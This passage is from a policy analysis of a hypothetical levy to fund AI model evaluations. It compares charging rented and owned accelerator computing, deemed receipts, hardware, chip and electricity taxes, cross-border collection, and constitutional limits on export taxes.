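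Copyright law requires these levies to match the harm that private copying does to artists, but a levy for AI testing would not have to meet a similar requirement. *Strato* still shows that a cloud provider is only one of several places to collect a levy. If lawmakers put a levy on buying accelerators and another on renting the same chips from a cloud provider, they would have to decide whether they meant to tax the same computing twice.

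### The recommender exclusion in the US export rule

The November 2026 export rule already distinguishes between uses of the same chips, because its license requirement for remote access doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes these as systems used mainly to suggest products, services or content, based on things like past purchases and search history. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists online retailers and social media companies among the users of these systems and explains that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat".

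The exclusion does not cover systems that incorporate generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). This is probably the hardest part of the distinction to apply. An online shop might use an ordinary recommender to choose ten pairs of shoes and a language model to explain why the customer would like them. Whether these count as one system or two could depend on how the shop's engineers happened to connect them.

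Classifiers would be of limited help. Developers train recommenders too, often on many accelerators at once, so a test that separates training from other work doesn't separate a recommender from a chatbot. The only AI workloads Gargiulo and Kulp recorded were language models, so their recordings don't show whether a power probe could tell a recommender from a chatbot. Anyone who relies on the exclusion has to report it to the Bureau of Industry and Security, so it is closer to an audited declaration than to automatic classification.

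A company also gains more by lying under the export rule than under a levy. A Chinese company that passes off a chatbot as a recommender could get computing power that the data center would otherwise need a license to supply, while an American company that told the same lie to avoid a levy would save 0.2 percent. The government therefore has good reason to investigate recommender claims under the export rule, even if similar claims would not be worth an auditor's time under a levy.

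A levy could also exempt recommenders, since testing whether a model can help someone break into a computer network has little to do with recommending products. The exemption would need a provision for changes of use, like the one Morrison Foerster describes in the export rule, because a customer can change what it runs at any time. If a retailer rented $40 million of accelerators for a year to run recommendations and began to train a language model on them in July, the simplest answer would be to end the exemption that month and count only the $20 million for the rest of the year. The retailer would then owe $20,000, but collecting it would depend on the retailer reporting the change.

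## Charging clusters that developers own

Suppose two rival developers train their models on identical clusters. One rents its cluster for $2.875 billion a year and pays an evaluation levy of $5.73 million, at a hypothetical rate of 0.2 percent on spending above $10 million. The other owns its cluster and pays no levy, because it has no rental bill.

No company would spend billions on a data center to save $5.73 million a year. But evaluators still have to test the models of developers that own their clusters, and the developers that rent pay for it. If ten developers of equal size needed testing and four of them owned their clusters, each of the six renters would pay a sixth of the cost, two-thirds more than the tenth it would pay if all ten rented.

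Some developers that own data centers, such as Google and Meta, are among the richest companies in the industry. According to Ramzanali, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, are five of the six public companies with the largest federal tax breaks, and these five companies' breaks totaled $75 billion in 2025.

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff expected hyperscalers to spend roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026. A rental levy would miss any of this computing that the owners keep for themselves. Under the valuation method explained below, the fund would lose about $100 million a year on the 2026 construction if owners kept a quarter of the computing, and about $200 million a year if they kept half.

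### A matching charge on own use

US states have a similar problem with ordinary goods. A company in a state with a 6 percent sales tax could buy a $100,000 machine from a seller elsewhere who doesn't charge the tax. States therefore also charge a use tax at the same rate, and the company owes the $6,000 directly to its state. A shop that buys goods tax-free for resale and then keeps some for its own use generally owes use tax on them too. A cloud provider that stops renting out 10,000 accelerators and trains its own model on them is much like that shop.

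A matching charge on own use would apply the levy's rate to the value of the computing that a developer does on its own accelerators. The developer would add this value to the amount it spends on rental, and one exemption would cover both. If a group rented $6 million of accelerators and did $9 million of computing on its own, it would owe $10,000 on the $5 million above the $10 million threshold.

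A use tax is weak because the authority depends on the buyer to report the purchase. In Wyoming Public Media's *Lawmakers consider higher taxes for data centers* (2026), the director of the state's revenue department explains that business tax returns show sales and the tax collected on them, but not purchases. So the department can't tell from the returns how much tax its exemptions cost. In 2023 it estimated that the state had missed out on about $22.6 million in sales and use tax, but only after two data centers in Cheyenne provided the information.

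An owner's levy return would therefore have to list each cluster, its cost and the number of hours the owner used it. The authority could check this against chip suppliers' sales reports. For example, a developer would struggle to hide 50,000 accelerators that Nvidia had reported selling to it.

Lawmakers can also undo a use tax with exemptions. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). If Congress gave data center owners a similar exemption from an evaluation levy, developers that rent their computing power would again pay the whole levy.

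A use tax is also simpler in one respect, because the company pays it once, on the machine's purchase price. A developer's use of its own cluster continues for years and has no yearly price, so the law has to set out how to calculate one.

### Who pays under Wyden's white paper

Wyden's proposed tax on data centers has the same problem, since a company that uses all its computing itself has no separate receipts from its data center. The white paper proposes calculating receipts for the data center.

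The operator would owe the tax. The operator is generally the company that runs and maintains the data center and can sell its services. This is often the legal owner, but if another company operates the data center or sells its services, that company would owe the tax.

An evaluation levy would need a different rule, because the company that runs the building may have nothing to do with the models. Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* explains that a real estate investment trust (REIT), a company that holds property for investors, often owns a data center's building, cooling plant and power distribution, while a tenant or a taxable subsidiary owns the AI servers and chips. If a developer installed its own accelerators in such a building, the landlord could count as the operator. The levy should charge the developer, because the developer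 decides what the accelerators run.

### Deemed receipts and their triggers

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff propose taxing the largest companies on their actual receipts or on deemed minimum receipts, whichever are greater. The deemed receipts would include part of the cost of a data center's buildings and equipment, the year's expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup based on returns in the technology industry. Multinational companies use a similar cost-plus method to set prices between their own subsidiaries.

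One of the white paper's two example triggers for this rule is a company having more than $25 billion in data center assets, measured by unadjusted basis, which is roughly what the company paid for them before depreciation. The rule would then cover every data center the company owned, leased or operated.

The other trigger is paying at least $2 billion a year for data center services. It would cover a developer that owns no data centers, but only at data centers where the developer uses more than half of the services. If a developer paid $2.4 billion a year and used 60 percent of one data center's services and 45 percent of another's, the deemed minimum would apply only to the first. A developer could try to stay just below half at every data center, although a large training run is harder to coordinate when it is split among distant sites.

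The proposal also covers companies that control a data center without owning it. Suppose a small company builds a $10 billion cluster for a developer, which guarantees the company's loans. The guarantee reduces the lender's risk, so the small company can borrow cheaply and charge the developer $2.4 billion a year instead of the $2.875 billion that the cost formula gives. The developer has in effect paid part of the rent through the guarantee. Under the greater-of test, the levy would apply to the $2.875 billion, and at 0.2 percent it would be $950,000 higher than a levy on the rent actually charged.

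These triggers are much too high for an evaluation levy. A developer that owned $24 billion of data centers, used them only for itself and bought little from others would have no actual or deemed receipts, while a rival that rented $50 million of accelerators would owe $80,000. To treat the two alike, Congress would have to apply the same threshold to a developer's use of its own data centers as to rentals.

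But a low threshold for own use would require many more organizations to value their own computers, which is another reason to prefer a higher one. Under the formula, a cluster that cost about $35 million has deemed receipts of $10 million a year, so a $10 million threshold would require some banks and universities to file returns. With a threshold of $50 million, the smallest taxable cluster would cost about $174 million.

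The white paper would exempt a company's small IT department if the company owned the equipment directly, used it for its own workforce and didn't sell AI, cloud computing or similar services. A levy that copied this exemption would again favor owners. A bank that ran a fraud detector on its own chips would pay nothing, while one that rented the same chips could owe the levy.

Wyden's staff would also reduce the tax on data centers with equipment from before 2024, when the building boom was only starting. In their example, a data center with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 pays 20 percent less tax. The largest companies would get no reduction. There is no reason to include this rule in an evaluation levy, because a model trained on old chips needs testing as much as one trained on new chips.

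### What changed between August and October

The October draft introduces the higher rate for hyperscalers' data centers and the use of the money for worker assistance. Both versions take away 100 percent bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in its first year, and Opportunity Zone benefits, which reduce taxes on investments in certain neighborhoods. The October draft also takes away the research credit, according to the Senate Finance Committee's announcement. Akin reports that a bipartisan group of House members had asked the Treasury on October 14 to look into reports that companies were claiming this credit for data center development, and that Senate Finance Democrats began a similar inquiry around the same time.

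The draft's change to REITs is narrower than the one in the August white paper, which would have denied the favorable tax rules to rent that any REIT receives from new data centers. According to the Cato Institute, the draft affects only REITs with less than 80 percent of their stock trading on a public exchange, and only newly acquired data centers with at least 25 megawatts of peak demand.

Mayer Brown's survey doesn't mention deemed receipts in the draft. The cost method and the triggers described above are the white paper's.

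### Valuing a $10 billion cluster

The white paper doesn't specify what share of the assets' cost would count each year or how large the markup would be. Suppose a developer uses all of a cluster that cost $10 billion, 20 percent of that cost counts each year, running costs are $0.5 billion, and the markup is 15 percent.

deemed receipts = (0.20 × $10 billion + $0.5 billion) × 1.15 = $2.875 billion

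levy = 0.002 × ($2.875 billion − $10 million) = $5.73 million

The owner now pays the same as the renter in the opening example. The levy depends mainly on the share of the cost that counts each year. It would be $4.58 million if that share were 15 percent and $6.88 million if it were 25 percent. The markup matters much less, since lowering it from 15 percent to 10 would reduce the levy by only $250,000.

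A model by the Tax Foundation, a think tank, provides a rough check on these numbers. The Bond Buyer describes it as a fictional data center that costs $1 billion and has $220 million in revenue. With the same percentages and $50 million in running costs, the formula gives deemed receipts of $287.5 million, 31 percent more than the model's revenue. The formula would give $220 million if the law counted about 14 percent of the data center's cost each year. That percentage may be more realistic for a whole data center, since the building lasts much longer than the chips. A law could also use separate percentages for the building and the chips.

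These errors are tolerable in a levy of 0.2 percent. The difference between counting 20 and 25 percent of a $10 billion cluster is $1.15 million a year. If Wyden's tax were set at 2 percent, for example, the difference would be $11.5 million, and a company would have good reason to hire experts to argue about the useful life of a chip.

At 20 percent a year, the whole cost has been counted after five years. The deemed receipts then fall to $575 million and the levy to $1.13 million, even if every chip still works. Some decline is fair because old chips usually rent for less than new ones. But H100s, which date from 2022, rented for more in late 2026 than at the start of that year. A minimum yearly percentage for equipment still in use would keep the deemed receipts from falling too far.

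The authority could avoid some of these problems by using market prices where it has them. If a cloud provider rents half of a cluster to unrelated customers for $1.5 billion, the other half is probably worth about $1.5 billion too. The cost formula is more useful for a company that owns its clusters and rents none of them to outsiders.

### When the owner rents out part of the cluster

The greater-of test works differently in a levy than in Wyden's tax. Suppose the cluster's owner rents half of it to outside developers for $1.5 billion and uses the other half itself. Wyden's tax would apply to the full $2.875 billion of deemed receipts, since they exceed the $1.5 billion in actual receipts. The operator owes the whole tax, so nobody else pays it on the rented half.

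Under an evaluation levy, the outside developers already owe up to $3 million on their rentals. If the owner also paid $5.73 million on the whole cluster, the rented half would be charged twice. The owner should pay only on the half it uses itself, which has deemed receipts of about $1.44 billion and a levy of $2.86 million.

The greater-of test is still useful for rentals between related companies. If the owner rented the whole cluster for $1.8 billion to a developer in which it held a 30 percent stake, the levy should apply to $2.875 billion instead of the rent, which would add $2.15 million to the levy.

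The law would also have to specify who pays the levy for hours when nobody uses the chips. A customer that reserves capacity pays for idle hours, so an owner should too. Otherwise the owner could avoid the levy on every idle chip by claiming that it was waiting for a customer. The law could divide idle time in proportion to use. If an owner used its chips for 60 percent of the year, rented them out for 20 percent and left them idle for the rest, it would be charged for three-quarters of the idle time and would pay the levy on 75 percent of the cluster in total.

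A new data center can also have high costs and few customers in its first year. Under the greater-of test, an operator with deemed receipts of $2.875 billion and actual receipts of $1 billion would pay on the $2.875 billion. If its actual receipts rose to $4 billion the following year, it would pay on those. Over the two years, it would pay on $6.875 billion, although it had received only $5 billion. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff say they may consider a limited credit for such cases. An evaluation levy would need such a credit less if it used deemed receipts only for an operator's own use and for related companies.

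A gross receipts tax can apply several times along a supply chain, as can Maryland's tax on data services. The Tax Foundation calls this tax pyramiding. An own-use charge could have the same effect if it applied to both the company that owns the chips and a subsidiary that runs models on them. The group should pay once, on the value of the computing, and the charge should exclude bills between the group's companies.

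### Other places to collect

A government could also charge for the computer hardware in a data center, for each chip sold or for electricity. None of these charges would require it to know whether a developer rents or owns the accelerators.

Alberta plans to charge a 2 percent levy on computer hardware from December 31, 2026. The levy will apply to grid-connected data centers that draw 75 megawatts or more, according to Mondaq. In the United States, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (Salinas, 2026) would tax the electricity that data centers use at one cent per kilowatt-hour.

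To compare these with an own-use charge, suppose that $7 billion of the cluster's $10 billion cost is computer hardware and that the cluster draws 200 megawatts on average. The table includes a hypothetical 0.41 percent charge on chip sales, which would raise about as much from this hardware as the own-use charge would in five years.

| Charge | What the $10 billion cluster pays | Hardware already installed | Non-AI use |
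|---|---|---|---|
| Own use, at 0.2 percent | $5.73 million a year | Included | Included if it runs on accelerators |
| Alberta's hardware levy | $140 million, before the tax credit | Treatment not specified by Mondaq | Included |
| Chip sale, at 0.41 percent | $28.7 million once | Excluded | Included if the chips are accelerators |
| Salinas's electricity tax | $17.5 million a year | Included | Included |

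If a government added a hardware, chip or electricity charge to a levy on rental, it would charge for the same computing twice. Cloud providers would raise their prices to cover the charge, and their customers would then pay the levy on the higher price.

### Alberta's hardware levy

Alberta doesn't charge sales or property tax on data center equipment, and the levy is a way to get revenue early. The province will let companies subtract the full levy from their Alberta corporate income tax, so it will cost them nothing once they owe enough tax. Mondaq points out that the levy remains a cost for companies whose profits are too small to use the credit.

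The credit would be a poor fit for an evaluation levy. A profitable technology company with its own data centers could subtract the whole charge from its tax bill, so taxpayers in general would pay for testing its models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not profitable, would bear the full cost if they owned similar hardware. Alberta has suggested it may let companies defer payment, which would help with cash flow but wouldn't remove this difference.

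Alberta's threshold would also miss some very large clusters. If each accelerator needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a developer could run 50,000 of them in a 70-megawatt data center without paying. The table converts several power thresholds into equivalent rental costs, using the same assumption and the October price of $2.74 an hour for an H100.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Accelerators | Equivalent yearly rental |
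|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | Salinas's electricity tax | About 700 | $17 million |
| 25 megawatts | Wyden's rule for private REITs | About 18,000 | $430 million |
| 50 megawatts | A House bill on data center tax breaks | About 36,000 | $860 million |
| 75 megawatts | Alberta's levy | About 54,000 | $1.3 billion |

A bill on Senator Mark Warner's website (U.S. Senate, 2026) also uses a 25-megawatt threshold to define the data centers it covers. Of these thresholds, only Salinas's is close to the $10 million in the hypothetical levy. Power is easy to measure, but a per-building threshold lets a company with many medium-sized data centers avoid a charge that a rival with one large data center has to pay. A levy should add up all the clusters a group uses, as it does with rental bills.

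Alberta's levy may not apply to many data centers for some years. Mondaq reports that the grid operator has limited new large connections to 1,200 megawatts in total through 2028, although developers have applied for more than 16,000. The limit leaves room for at most 16 data centers of 75 megawatts. A data center with its own power plant and no grid connection would be exempt, but most large ones want a connection as a backup.

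### A charge when chips are sold

Ramzanali's catalogue includes a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. A charge on chip sales would involve very few sellers. It would also remove the need to value a developer's use of its own chips, since the developer would pay the same percentage when buying them as a cloud provider buying chips to rent out.

The charge would be due before the cluster had earned anything. The Bond Buyer reports that in the Tax Foundation's model, first-year taxes in Santa Clara, California, which has a high sales tax that applies to servers, equal 263 percent of the data center's long-run average yearly profit, compared with 7 percent in Charlotte, North Carolina. A charge of 0.41 percent is too small to create a burden like Santa Clara's, but a developer that closed its cluster after two years would have paid for five years of testing.

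Its main weakness is that it would miss the chips companies already have. A charge that began in 2028 would not cover chips that hyperscalers bought in 2026, and buyers would have a reason to order early. Congress could also charge for chips already in use on the starting date, but the government would then have to find and value them, which is most of the work of administering an own-use charge.

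Google's own accelerators are also hard to value. Google pays other companies to manufacture them, but that price doesn't include Google's design work. A charge based on Nvidia's full sale price but only on Google's manufacturing cost would favor Google, so the law would again need a method for calculating a value.

A chip seller also doesn't know whether a buyer will train a chatbot or simulate the climate, and the buyer may do both over the chip's life. Refunding scientists would require the same evidence about workloads as refunding a levy on rentals.

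A charge on chip sales would have to replace any existing rental levy. With both in place, charges on the $10 billion cluster would total about $57 million over five years instead of $29 million. Congress could exempt chips already charged at sale from the rental levy, but a cloud provider with old and new chips in one cluster would then have to list them on separate lines of the same invoice.

### Taxing the electricity

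Salinas's bill is a few pages long and doesn't require anyone to calculate a rental value. It covers facilities with a capacity or peak load of more than one megawatt that primarily contain equipment to process, store or transmit digital information. The tax would apply to all electricity used after the bill became law, including electricity used by chips already installed. An owner and a cloud provider with identical clusters would pay the same.

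The bill imposes the tax "on each data center" but does not specify whether the owner, the operator or the tenants must pay. In a building with ten tenants, these could all be different companies. Wyden's white paper is clearer about who must pay, and an electricity tax could use a similar definition of the operator.

The tax would also apply to the computing used for a bank's customer records or a film studio's archive, because the bill doesn't distinguish AI from other computing. Salinas's revenue estimate of $1.76 billion a year implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours taxed at one cent each, or an average load of about 20,000 megawatts. Raising $100 million a year for a testing fund would take a rate of only about 0.06 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the bank and the film studio would still have to pay it.

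Separate meters for the rooms that hold accelerators would exclude most of this other computing, though not scientific simulation run on accelerators. The metered total would have to include a share of the cooling, as the rental levy does.

Like the tax on chip calculations discussed earlier, an electricity charge falls as developers become more efficient, even though their models still need as much testing. That is an advantage in an electricity tax meant to offset the burden on the grid. *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* (Jacobs) reports that Senator Warren supports an excise tied to energy use partly because it could help cover costs that now appear in household electricity bills.

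An own-use charge is a better addition to the rental charge than an electricity tax because, like the rental charge, it applies to the value of the computing. It requires more paperwork, but only from owners of large clusters, who already have to keep records of what they paid for their chips.

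## Foreign clouds and foreign customers

A levy on both rented and owned accelerators in the United States can still miss those that American developers use abroad. An American developer can rent from a cloud provider in Norway or build its own cluster in Finland. Congress would also have to decide whether the levy applies when a French developer rents from a provider in Virginia.

With the levy still at 0.2 percent, an American developer that has used up its exemption at home owes $2 million on an extra $1 billion of computing. Whether the authority receives that $2 million depends on where the chips are and who owns them.

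### Four cross-border cases

If the developer rents from a Norwegian provider with no office or data center in the United States, the US tax authority can't easily fine the provider or seize its property. But it can audit the developer, so the law should make the developer report the rental and pay the $2 million itself.

If the developer rents from an American provider's data centers in Ireland, the provider can add the levy to the bill as it does at home. But both companies may sign through Irish subsidiaries, so on paper neither the buyer nor the seller is American. The law should still count the rental toward the American developer's total and make the provider's American parent responsible for collecting the levy. American companies must already file a yearly IRS form about the foreign companies they control.

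A developer with its own cluster abroad should pay the same own-use charge as it would at home. Otherwise it could avoid the charge by building in Finland instead of Ohio.

A French developer that rents computing power in Virginia is easy to charge, because an American provider sends the bill. Whether the developer should pay is less clear. Its models may need testing as much as an American rival's, and an exemption would let it pay slightly less than its rivals in American data centers. But if France had a levy too, the developer might pay twice for the same computing. Income taxes have the same problem, and the usual solution is for a company's home country to subtract the tax paid abroad from what the company owes.

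| Case | Who pays the authority | What the authority can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer, foreign cloud | The developer | The developer's accounts and bank payments | The provider may refuse to confirm the bill |
| American developer, American provider's data center abroad | The provider | The provider's billing records | Contracts between foreign subsidiaries |
| American developer, own cluster abroad | The developer | Group accounts and chip sellers' reports | No market price |
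| Foreign developer, American cloud | The provider | The provider's invoices | The customer's parent company is abroad |

### Four ways to collect

One method is to require foreign sellers to register with the tax authority, add the tax to their invoices and file returns like domestic companies. The European Union does this with value-added tax for foreign companies that sell digital services to consumers, and lets them file a single return covering all member countries. It puts the duty on sellers because it can't expect millions of people to declare the tax on their streaming subscriptions.

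An evaluation levy would apply to far fewer customers, all of them large, so the authority could collect it without requiring foreign providers to register. Providers whose customers want the levy on the invoice could still register voluntarily. The authority could compare a registered provider's returns with its customers' returns, but to inspect the provider's books it would need the provider's consent or help from the provider's government.

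When one business sells a service to another across a border, the buyer usually accounts for the VAT, under a rule called the reverse charge. Suppose a French company buys €1 million of cloud computing from an American provider, which charges no VAT. The company reports that it owes €200,000 in French VAT, at the 20 percent rate. If it uses the computing for its ordinary taxable business, it deducts that amount on the same return and pays no VAT on the purchase. The tax office collects VAT later, when the company sells its own products.

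The reverse charge would work for the developer that rents in Norway, but the developer would have more reason to cheat than the French company does. A levy has no matching deduction, so the developer would save money on each dollar of rental it left off its return. The authority would have to check the return against the developer's contracts and payments. A payment of $1 billion is hard to hide from an auditor, though the developer could describe part of it as consulting or storage.

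Under withholding, the foreign seller legally owes the tax, but the buyer deducts it from the payment. On a $1 billion bill, the developer would send the Norwegian provider $998 million and the US government $2 million. Cloud contracts may require the buyer to make up the difference. The price would then rise to about $1.002 billion, so that the provider still received $1 billion. If the buyer fails to withhold, it can owe the tax itself.

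The United States already withholds 30 percent from some payments to foreigners, but generally only on income from American sources. A fee for computing done in Norway normally falls outside that rule, so Congress would have to write a new one. The federal excise tax on foreign insurance is a closer model. An American business that buys casualty insurance from a foreign insurer generally owes 4 percent of the premium, and whoever sends the premium abroad pays the tax to the IRS.

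FastDemocracy's *S 2976* (2025) lists a Senate bill that would place an excise tax on American taxpayers' payments to foreign persons for services to US consumers. The tax might not cover payments for a training run, because the run produces a model long before any consumer uses it. Withholding also fails if a developer's Irish subsidiary pays a Norwegian cloud provider from an Irish bank account, because no payment leaves the United States.

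The remaining option is to charge the developer on its worldwide computing. After the year ends, the developer files one return for its whole corporate group, listing rented and owned accelerators in every country. It applies one exemption and subtracts any levy its cloud providers have already collected.

Suppose a group rents $250 million of accelerators in the United States and $50 million from a foreign cloud, and owns a cluster in Finland with deemed receipts of $100 million. The group owes $780,000 on the $390 million above the threshold. Its American providers have collected $480,000, so it pays the remaining $300,000 with its return.

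A corporate group's worldwide compute is the best basis for the levy, because the amount doesn't depend on where the developer puts its chips or which subsidiary signs the contract. The authority can check the developer's return against the group's audited accounts, and cloud providers' reports would cover most of the rented compute. The figures would be least certain for small foreign clouds and for chips bought secondhand abroad.

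### What Wyden's staff left open

The tax in Senator Wyden's August white paper would apply to operators' data centers in the United States. The Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff left open how to treat foreign data centers that serve the American market. They wanted to consider America's lead in advanced data centers and how far non-tax barriers would keep companies from moving abroad.

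The staff were more definite about data centers in space. The tax would apply to any services these data centers provide to American customers. If an operator claimed that its satellite wasn't an American asset, American taxpayers would have to withhold tax from their payments to the operator. The same method would work for a data center in Norway, but the staff hadn't decided whether to use it on foreign data centers.

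The Senate Finance Committee's October announcement of the draft bill doesn't mention foreign or space data centers. Neither do the accounts of the draft by Mayer Brown and the Cato Institute, so it is unclear from these sources whether the withholding tax survived.

The question matters more for Wyden's tax than for an evaluation levy. His tax falls on the operator of an American data center, and an operator that builds abroad instead has no American receipts from that data center. An evaluation levy falls on the customer, who remains American wherever the data center is.

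### What moving $1 billion of rental would save

The table shows how much an American developer would save, at three levy rates, by moving $1 billion of cloud rental abroad if the levy did not apply there. The first is the invented rate used here, the second is one reading of Wyden's "low single-digit rate", and the third is the rate Senator Gallego proposes. The last two columns again use $2.74 an hour and 1.4 kilowatts for each H100.

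| Rate | Yearly saving | Saving per chip-hour | Electricity price difference that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | $2 million | 0.5 cents | 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| 3 percent | $30 million | 8 cents | 6 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| 10 percent | $100 million | 27 cents | 20 cents per kilowatt-hour |

A levy of 0.2 percent matters far less than ordinary differences in price. The rental price of a B300 fell by about 7 percent over a few weeks in November 2026. On $1 billion of rental, a 7 percent discount saves $70 million, 35 times the $2 million levy. One cent more per kilowatt-hour would cost the provider about $5 million a year, so a developer that moved to a country with slightly more expensive power could lose more than it saved.

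At a rate of 10 percent, the levy would come to twenty cents per kilowatt-hour. That is more than most American factories pay for electricity, so cheap power at home couldn't make up for it. At 3 percent, avoiding the levy would probably save enough to settle the choice between two otherwise similar sites.

Distance does little to stop developers from moving their computing to foreign clouds. A signal takes about a fifth of a second to travel from the American east coast to India and back. That delay is awkward in a voice conversation but hardly noticeable in a written answer that takes ten seconds to generate. Training is the easiest work to move once the developer has copied its data, because no users are waiting for it.

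European law restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries, so a company that handles European medical records may need computing in Europe regardless of the levy. These rules matter less for training on public text, where security may be a bigger concern because the developer has to trust a foreign site with its finished model. The head of Australia's intelligence agency recently warned that the country's data centers could attract interference by foreign states, according to Information Age.

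Finding enough chips is the largest practical obstacle to moving abroad, though it is easier than it was. One billion dollars rents about 42,000 H100s for a year, and few providers have that many free in one place. But the data centers in Asia that lost their Chinese customers in November were looking for American ones. A developer with a reservation at home also can't move its work abroad without paying twice, so any moves would happen mainly when contracts end.

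Several critics of data center taxes expect companies to leave. The Tax Foundation argues that denying AI data centers an immediate deduction for their equipment may drive investment overseas. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and the apparent frontrunner to chair a proposed House committee on AI, has given a similar warning about limits on construction, according to Mayer Brown. The Cato Institute claims that Wyden's excise could push total taxes on data centers above 100 percent of profits in some parts of the country.

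A tax on receipts can have that effect because it ignores costs. If an operator makes a profit of $50 million on $1 billion of receipts and can't raise its prices, a 3 percent tax takes $30 million, or 60 percent of the profit, before any other tax. A 0.2 percent levy would take $2 million, or 4 percent. The warnings about relocation are reasonable for the larger taxes but not for a small levy, especially one the developer would still owe after moving abroad.

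### India's tax holiday

Other governments are trying to attract data centers. On February 1, 2026, India's finance minister proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from Indian data centers. The Indian Express' *Cloud giants cheer Budget 2026 proposal for tax-free ride* (2026) explains that an Indian company must own and operate the data center under a government-approved scheme. The foreign provider buys the data center's services and sells computing to its own customers.

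The tax holiday would apply to the foreign provider's income, but the Indian company would still owe tax on its profit. If the two companies are related, Indian tax officials would accept a price of up to 15 percent above the data center's costs. A data center with costs of $600 million could charge its foreign affiliate $690 million, and India would tax the $90 million profit.

India's tax holiday could be worth much more to a provider than avoiding a small levy. If India would otherwise have taxed $50 million of the provider's profit at 35 percent, the holiday would save it $17.5 million. The provider could pass some of that on to developers through lower prices. India also has enough data center capacity for a large customer. The 42,000 chips in the example need about 58 megawatts, and forecasters expected India to have more than 2,000 megawatts by the end of 2026.

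The tax holiday wouldn't cancel a worldwide American levy, because the holiday applies to the provider's income and the levy is charged to the developer. An American developer that rented $1 billion of accelerators in India would still owe $2 million.

To qualify for the holiday, foreign providers would have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which could help India collect a levy of its own. India could make that reseller the collecting provider, and its tax office could inspect the reseller's books without help from another government. A country that required a local reseller for every foreign cloud would rarely need a reverse charge, though small foreign providers might decide not to sell there.

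### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

On November 20, 2026, President Trump said he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centers in other countries. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*, he gave no details and had not yet told his officials. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, and Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections.

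Trump named Google's plan to invest $15 billion in AI and energy infrastructure in Finland, including three data centers. He didn't explain whether the tax would also apply to data centers that American companies only lease. In Australia, co-location providers, which rent out space to other companies, own 87 percent of data center capacity, according to the head of an industry group quoted in Information Age. OpenAI expects to be the first major customer of one of these providers' planned data centers in Sydney, and a developer in Queensland has named Anthropic as its long-term main tenant. A tax that applied only to companies that build abroad would not cover OpenAI's or Anthropic's use of these sites.

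Trump's tax would also have a different purpose from an evaluation levy. A levy at the same rate everywhere gives a developer no tax reason to prefer Ohio or Finland, while Trump's tax would penalize building in Finland. Companies sometimes have good reasons to build abroad. Australia's deputy prime minister pointed out that American companies would be vulnerable if they kept all their infrastructure in the United States.

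### The ban on taxing exports

The US Constitution limits what Congress can charge foreign customers. It provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The ban has no exception for small or fair taxes. A French developer that rents cloud computing in Virginia could argue that it is buying an American export.

In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the Supreme Court applied the ban to the tax on foreign insurance. IBM had shipped products to its subsidiaries abroad, which insured the shipments with foreign insurers. The government argued that the tax was constitutional because it didn't single out exports. The Court disagreed, 6–2, following a 1915 ruling that treated a tax on insuring exported goods as a tax on the goods themselves.

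*United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) concerned a charge that exporters paid for harbor maintenance, set at 0.125 percent of the value of their cargo. The government called it a fee for using the harbors, which the Constitution would allow. The Supreme Court unanimously held that it was a tax, because the value of a ship's cargo is a poor measure of how much the ship uses a harbor.

An evaluation levy would probably fail the same test for a user fee. The levy depends on how much a customer spends on accelerators, and two customers with equal bills can have models that cost very different amounts to evaluate. Congress couldn't avoid the ban on export taxes by calling the levy a user fee.

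But neither ruling decides whether renting a computer to a foreigner exports an "article". Both cases involved physical goods that left the country, whereas a rented chip stays in Virginia while the customer sends instructions and receives results. US tax regulations classify cloud computing as a service. The insurance in *IBM* was also a service, but the Court struck down the tax on it because the insurance was closely tied to goods being exported.

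The French developer's best argument is that its finished model is an article, and that downloading the model to France exports it. Even then, the levy would fall on the computing that produced the model, and the Court has long allowed general taxes on making goods that the maker later exports. In 1904, it upheld a tax on a type of cheese that the manufacturer had made for export.

A court would therefore probably uphold a levy on foreign customers, provided American customers paid the same rate. No ruling settles the point, so the law should keep the rest of the levy in force if a court strikes this part down. An American developer that rents or builds computing capacity abroad has a weaker case against the levy, because it is buying computing from another country or using chips that have already arrived there.

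A charge on exported chips would be much riskier. Ramzanali includes an export fee on AI chips among his 34 taxes, and a chip is plainly an article. When Nvidia agreed in August 2025 to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from certain sales to China, critics called this an unconstitutional export tax.

### Disputes over digital taxes

Trade partners may object even to a levy that is legal at home. Several countries charge digital services taxes on the revenue that large internet companies earn from their residents. France introduced one at 3 percent in 2019. The US government considered it discriminatory, because most of the companies that owed it were American, and threatened tariffs on French goods. In June 2025, Canada agreed to drop its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

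Congress considered tax penalties for such countries the same month. Mayer Brown's *US Senate Finance Committee Makes Changes To Proposed Section 899* (2025) describes a Senate draft that counted every digital services tax as discriminatory and let the Treasury secretary add other taxes to the list. The draft would have tightened a minimum tax for companies from countries with discriminatory taxes. A harsher penalty, which raised tax rates by up to 15 percentage points, would have applied only to countries with "extraterritorial" taxes. Congress dropped the section before passing the larger bill.

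A British evaluation levy could provoke a similar reaction if Britain charged American developers on their worldwide computing simply because they had British users. It would be easier to defend if Britain charged British developers on their worldwide computing and foreign developers only on the computing they rented in Britain. Both groups should pay the same rate above the same threshold. The levy might still raise most of its money from American companies, but only because they rented most of the chips.

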